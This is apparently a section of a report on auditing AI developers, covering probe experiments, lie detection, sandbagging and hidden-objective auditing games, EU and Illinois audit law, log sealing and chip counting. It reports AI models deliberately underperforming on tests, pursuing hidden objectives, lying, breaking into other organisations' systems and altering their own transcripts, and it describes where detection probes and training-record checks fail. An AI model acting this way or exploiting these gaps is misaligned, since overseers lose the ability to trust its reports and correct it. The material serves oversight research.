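Developers often resist giving auditors access to a model's internal values, so it would be useful to know whether more queries or more computing power could substitute for that access. Goyal, Cen and Ho measured this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026). They represented the auditor by a "probe", a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and gives a verdict. They varied what the probe could see, how many queries it received and how large it was, and ran each combination 64 times.

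The probes had three tasks: estimating a fairness gap like the lender's, detecting when a developer had passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another, and detecting lies by language models. A "hidden layer" is an intermediate stage of the model's calculation.

| | Fairness gap | Swapped responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
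| Access, from least to most | Yes-or-no prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Yes-or-no prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, six hidden layers |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | From 100 up to 3,000 transcripts of each language model |
| Size of probe, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

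For estimating the fairness gap, access to internal values mattered less than the number of queries or the size of the probe. With a reasonably large probe, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and more access by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Google's argument for testing inputs and outputs is fairly sound for this kind of question. But the figures come from the best of the 64 runs at each setting, and an auditor who didn't already know the true gap could not tell which run was best.

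Probes needed access to more than yes-or-no predictions to detect swapped responses. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A probe that saw only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or number of queries. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model.

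Detection also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In the main experiment, each false response came from an input with the opposite prediction but similar confidence. When the confidence didn't have to be similar, the raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection.

In this task, the developer gave the auditor internal values that it had computed on the wrong input. Such access still requires trusting the developer. An auditor with a copy of the model could run the right input and compare the results. A developer more determined to cheat might also invent internal values that fit the false answer, and Goyal and colleagues note that an auditor would need a more sophisticated probe to detect this.

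For lies, adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The table gives the average scores of the largest probes, where "outputs only" means the reply text and word probabilities.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, outputs only | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
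|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

On average, having thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for the missing layer. The extra transcripts more than made up for it on Mistral and just made up for it on Gemma, but fell far short on Qwen. A regulator who set access rules after testing only Mistral would therefore underestimate what an auditor of Qwen needs. For this task, a developer might reasonably offer access to one layer instead of the whole model, though an auditor would still do best with both the layer and many transcripts.

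### The known answers behind a lie detector

All these probes learned from examples with known answers. The researchers had measured each classifier's fairness gap on 10,000 further cases and had swapped the responses themselves. For the lies, they used a published collection that labels each reply as honest or false. Its creators had first checked what each model answered when nobody gave it a reason to lie.

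Those labels are a baseline, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model may not have one. The auditor could use a probe trained on another kind of lie, but Goyal and colleagues found that this works much less well. They trained their probes on cases in which someone had instructed the model to deceive. With the most data and full access, the probes scored 0.99 on new examples of that kind. They averaged 0.67 on three other kinds, such as denying knowledge to a user who had announced a harmful plan. When the model lied by choosing a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, the probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing.

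More training data made probes that used hidden layers slightly worse on average at detecting new kinds of lie, though it helped in some combinations of model and lie. The probes may have learned to recognise the instruction to lie more than the lie itself. An auditor would see an excellent score on familiar examples and have no warning that the probe would fail on a new kind of lie.

The three tasks are only examples. The classifiers in two of them had just five inputs, and the lies came from a standard dataset instead of real use. A better method might achieve more with the same access, so the scores are a minimum for what an auditor could do. The results still suggest that negotiators should agree on what an auditor should look for before they argue about access. The OpenAI agreements of November 2026 partly do this by giving each assessor a different subject.

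### Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can also test human auditors with an auditing game, in which one team gives a model a hidden property and another tries to find it. The organisers know what the property is, so they can score the result.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), cited by Goyal and colleagues, describes a game in which teams audited a model trained to pursue a goal they did not know. A team with the model's weights (its internal numbers) and training data discovered the goal, while a team that could only send questions and read the answers did not. The result suggests that deeper access helps, but the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The teams may also have differed in skill. An auditor who receives the weights but not the training data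 might not have the same success.

### Finding models that underperform on purpose

A model is "sandbagging" when it does worse in a test than it could. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a game to see whether auditors could detect it. A model might sandbag to avoid restrictions. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, for example through a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge, and a dishonest developer could train a model to sandbag.

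One team prepared five versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3. Two of them scored at least 10 percentage points lower on some tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three had no hidden abilities, but the team gave them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors did not have the password, but they could compare the five versions with a weaker model that they knew had no hidden abilities.

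In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine internal values. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have gotten by calling every model a sandbagger.

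The auditors failed to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts because the other team had trained them to imitate a weaker model. Probes of internal values did better and correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tests. But the probes also raised false alarms when honest models behaved oddly, and the auditors struggled to tell when to trust them. These results are evidence against Tlaie and Farrell's hope that internal inspection would reveal hidden capabilities in any setting.

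Training was the most useful method. Every sandbagger returned to full performance after the auditors trained it on a single correct answer to a question from the test. Some honest models improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, and can train it on a few correct answers, test it again and treat the higher score as its ability.

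The game may make detection look harder than it usually is, because the other team designed the models to defeat the auditors. It may also make the remedy look easier, because password locks are simple and a model that underperformed deliberately, without being trained to, might resist retraining. Taylor and colleagues had only one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a practice game, so they do not claim a general success rate. They also used tests with clear right answers, which many real tasks lack.

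In a real audit, there may be no known password that reveals the model's true ability. The auditors would also need permission to train the model, which black-box access does not provide. They would need correct answers to the same kind of question, because training on other tasks did not work. In the game, those answers came from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model. If the audited model were the most capable in existence, human specialists would have to write them.

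## Securing an AI developer's records by law and by technical means

The auditors in the sandbagging game could train the models because the organisers let them. In a real audit, the developer decides whether to allow this, unless a law requires it. A legal right to a record is useless if the developer never kept the record or changed it before the auditor asked. Laws can help auditors get access, and several technical methods can lock a record's contents before anyone has a reason to alter them.

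### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Enforcement starts with a request for information under Article 91, which can cover any documents needed to show compliance. The Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

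According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the first requests date from 24 August. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, said both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But the Commission had no overall view and had learned of some cases from the press, so it asked how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A company in that position would give an incomplete answer even if it answered honestly.

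Under *Article 92*, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so if the answers are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, sets out the access the Commission may require, including the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change the system while it runs. This may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees", which OpenAI's assessors have had to negotiate for.

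When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence, but it may count against the assessors who know OpenAI's systems best. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests, so that the developer cannot study them. That would leave a gap in the developer's log, so the Commission would need its own record to show later what happened.

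A developer that refuses access risks a fine. For breaches such as inadequate safeguards, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. If the Commission has initial evidence of a breach, it can also keep a model off the market in urgent cases.

It is less clear whether these powers cover models that a company uses only internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the agent attacks. But KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* points out that Article 55 requires developers of the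 riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks from developing them. The Commission probably has a stronger case for a model that the company later released than for one it never released. The regulation on access also doesn't mention incident logs, so the Commission would probably have to request them under Article 91.

By early December the European Commission had sent only requests for information, but it was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission has also invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded assessors. Its *Call for participants* asks whether such assessors should see internal-only models, deployment logs and incident records, and on what grounds a developer may redact their reports.

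### Annual audits in Illinois

Of the three American states with laws on the most capable AI models, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each year an outside auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law and with its own published safety framework.

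The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict notes and copies. The auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat. The Act also does not provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's checks.

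The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act lists failing to have an audit as a violation but does not list refusing to give the auditor a document. The state's attorney general could argue that an audit without the document is not the audit the Act requires. Even if that argument succeeded, a $1 million penalty would be only 0.2% of the smallest covered company's annual revenue.

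Publicity may put more pressure on a developer than the fine does. The auditor's report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, and the developer must publish the report within 30 days. But the developer may redact trade secrets and security details, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

Under the Act, a developer's framework must address the risks of using its own models internally, and every three months the developer must normally send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks. The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the definition is narrow. Most categories of incident require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. An attack like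 the one on Hugging Face might fall outside all of these categories.

Employees who work on these risks can report a violation to the attorney general, and the developer cannot forbid this by contract. Such reports could reveal incidents that the developer left off its list.

California has no audit requirement. Its bill AB 1405, introduced in 2025, provides for a public register where AI auditors enrol and people can report auditors' misconduct. The register helps people check an auditor's record, but it gives auditors no right to see a developer's models or logs. Brundage and colleagues propose a stronger form of oversight, an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

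Under the voluntary White House accord, an assessor can see a developer's internal models and logs only if the developer consents, and the developer faces no legal penalty for refusing. Members of Congress have released a draft law, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper lists it among the proposals under which independent audits are being considered.

The Illinois provisions on audits and incidents don't specify which logs or checkpoints a developer must keep, so an auditor in 2028 may have a right to every necessary document but find that the important ones don't exist.

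### Sealing logs as a system writes them

A developer can make later changes to a log detectable by publishing digests of it, the short numbers that would seal North Korea's list of sites. A log grows all the time, so the developer links the digests in a chain:

1. At the end of each hour, a program takes that hour's records and adds the previous hour's digest.
2. It hashes them together and sends the new digest to several outsiders, such as a regulator and two auditors, who note when it arrived.
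3. The developer keeps the records.
4. Months later, an auditor picks an hour at random and asks for its records.
5. The auditor hashes them with the previous digest and compares the result with the digest that arrived at the time.

If someone deletes a line from the March logs, the digest covering that line no longer matches. If they recalculate it, they must also recalculate every later digest, and the new digests won't match the originals that outsiders already hold. A year of hourly digests takes only about 280 kilobytes, so nearly all of the expense is in storing the logs.

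The chain protects only what enters the log. Some of OpenAI's agents altered their own transcripts, and if they had done so before the hour ended, the digest would have sealed the altered version. The developer therefore has to record activity on a system that its models can't write to, and seal the records as quickly as possible.

### Re-running part of the training

A sealed training log might still describe training that never took place. An auditor can test it by repeating a small part of the work:

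1. Before training starts, the developer commits to the code, the order of the data and the random numbers it will use.
2. It saves a checkpoint every hour and sends out the digest.
3. After training ends, the auditor picks several hours at random.
4. For each one, the developer supplies the checkpoint from the start of the hour, the data and the code.
5. The auditor repeats the hour of training on trusted computers and compares the result with the checkpoint from the end of the hour.

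The auditor should also check the first checkpoint in the chain. A new model starts as random numbers, so if this checkpoint matches the random numbers the developer committed to, the model had no earlier training. If the developer started from an older model, the auditor needs that model's records too. The Illinois Act counts the computation used to train both models towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

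Training a model on 20,000 chips for 100 days, or 2,400 hours, costs $96 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. If the records for a tenth of those hours are false, an auditor needs to repeat 29 randomly chosen hours of the training to have a 95% chance of including at least one with false records. That costs about $1.2 million. If the records for only 1% of the hours are false, the auditor needs to repeat about 280 hours, which costs about $11 million.

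Storage is another expense. To be able to resume training from a checkpoint, the developer must save several numbers for each parameter. At 14 bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 14 terabytes, and 2,400 checkpoints take up about 34,000 terabytes. Saving one checkpoint a day would reduce the total to 1,400 terabytes, but the auditor would then have to repeat a whole day of training for each sample.

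The repeated result may also differ slightly from the original. Chips round their results, and large computers don't always add numbers in the same order, so small differences build up. The auditor has to accept some difference, which a forger can exploit. Hengrui Jia and colleagues demonstrated this kind of check in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), using image classifiers far smaller than today's leading models. Other researchers later forged training records that passed it, so the method needs more work before an auditor could rely on it against a determined cheat.

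### Proving which model gave an answer

If an auditor suspects that the interface is connected to a substitute model, the developer could resolve the doubt with a zero-knowledge proof, the idea behind the neutron test for warheads. The developer commits to the model's weights before the audit and attaches a proof to each answer. The auditor can then confirm that the committed weights produce that answer to the question asked, without seeing the weights.

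To make the proof, the developer's computer writes the model's calculation as a long list of equations. The proof system combines the equations so that a mistake anywhere would almost certainly show up at a randomly chosen point, so the auditor needs to check only a few points. This takes much less time than repeating the calculation.

Producing the proof is slow. zkLLM, a system presented in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Newer systems may be faster, but the leading models are probably much larger. At 15 minutes each, proofs for the 300 test questions in the earlier refusal example would take 75 hours on one machine, and proofs for a million answers would take more than 28 years. The method therefore suits an audit sample but not every answer a model gives.

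Secure hardware is much faster. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement of which program and weights it has loaded. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can run in a protected mode that supports this. In 2024 tests, this mode slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%.

But the auditor then has to trust both the manufacturer and that the developer has not tampered with the chip. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has. Seals and cameras would make such tampering harder, as they do in a nuclear plant.

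Neither method shows that the public is using the same model. Showing this would require ordinary customers to receive proofs too, or auditors to collect them through ordinary accounts.

### Counting chips

A developer can easily copy a model or hide a log, but training a leading model requires thousands of specialised chips, along with buildings, electricity and cooling. An inventory of chips therefore resembles arms control more than most AI audits do. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argues that, with enough preparation, states could verify an agreement on large-scale training with no more difficulty than they overcame in nuclear arms control.

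Inspections would take considerable preparation. Researchers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' data, and states would need to set up a limited inspection system early that they could strengthen quickly if they later had the political will. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less, if the rules covered only large-scale work in data centres.

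Inspectors would need to verify an opening count of each developer's chips. They could ask the developer to list its sites and the serial number of every chip, and compare the list with chip makers' sales records. They could then send a fresh random number to each chip in a sample, and the chip would sign it with its built-in key. If inspectors do this at every site at the same time, a developer can't move chips between sites to hide a shortfall.

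Electricity use provides a separate check on the declared number of chips. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 20,000 declared chips need 30 megawatts. If a power company's records show 45 megawatts, the extra power could run up to 10,000 undeclared chips. After the opening count, inspectors could update the inventory with a material balance of purchases, sales and scrapped chips.

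A chip count can also help test whether a developer's logs are complete. If 20,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and run at 40% of capacity, they do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. Suppose the developer's records account for 2.3 × 10²⁶ of these, divided between training, experiments and serving customers, leaving about 0.2 × 10²⁶ unaccounted for. If the chips really ran at 50%, the gap would be about 0.85 × 10²⁶, still too small for a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations. The inspectors could rule out such a run at the declared sites, provided the developer had not disguised training as something else.

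Undeclared sites are harder to monitor, as nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have no known major failures, but that record can't include violations that went undetected. Baker also notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and emit radiation. Chips don't emit radiation, and 1,000 of them might use no more power than an ordinary factory.

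Chips sold before the count began are a particular problem. Suppose manufacturers have sold five million and inspectors can trace 98% of them. The other 100,000, gathered in one place and running at the same speed as before, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Most of the missing chips might be broken or scattered among thousands of small owners, but inspectors could not tell this from the sales records. The gap would shrink slowly as old chips failed, but in the meantime inspectors would be in much the same position as they are with Iran's centrifuges.

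A register of new chips would still be worth starting because it would stop the gap from growing. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems developed from weaker ones. A country could start registering chips as they leave the factory, before any treaty requires it.

### A sound proof of the wrong claim

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that technical verification can create misplaced trust. To prove something about an AI system mathematically, researchers first have to turn a complicated question into a precise statement. Paris and colleagues argue that existing methods contain systematic errors in this step, which leave loopholes for dishonest developers.

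Verified records can still be poor evidence of safety. Suppose a developer proves that a model answered 95% of the questions in a safety test correctly. The proof may be valid even if the developer trained the model on those questions, or if the test has little to do with safety. Legal audits can fail in the same way. In Illinois, an auditor will check whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a developer could pass more easily with a weak framework than with a demanding one.

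This is a reason to claim less for the proof, but the proof is still useful. An auditor might report that a log has not changed since 3 March, or that a certain set of weights produced an answer. Either fact would have helped in an investigation like the one at OpenAI, though neither shows that the model is safe. People still have to judge whether the test is good and whether the log covers the right systems. Paris and colleagues call for combining technical and non-technical checks.

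If a developer begins sealing its logs in January 2027, the seals will reveal any later change, but they can't show whether the logs from summer 2026 were already false. Sealing the older logs is still worthwhile because it would prevent further changes while the European Commission decides what to investigate. For the first Illinois audits in 2028, developers would need to begin sealing their records before the period those audits will examine.
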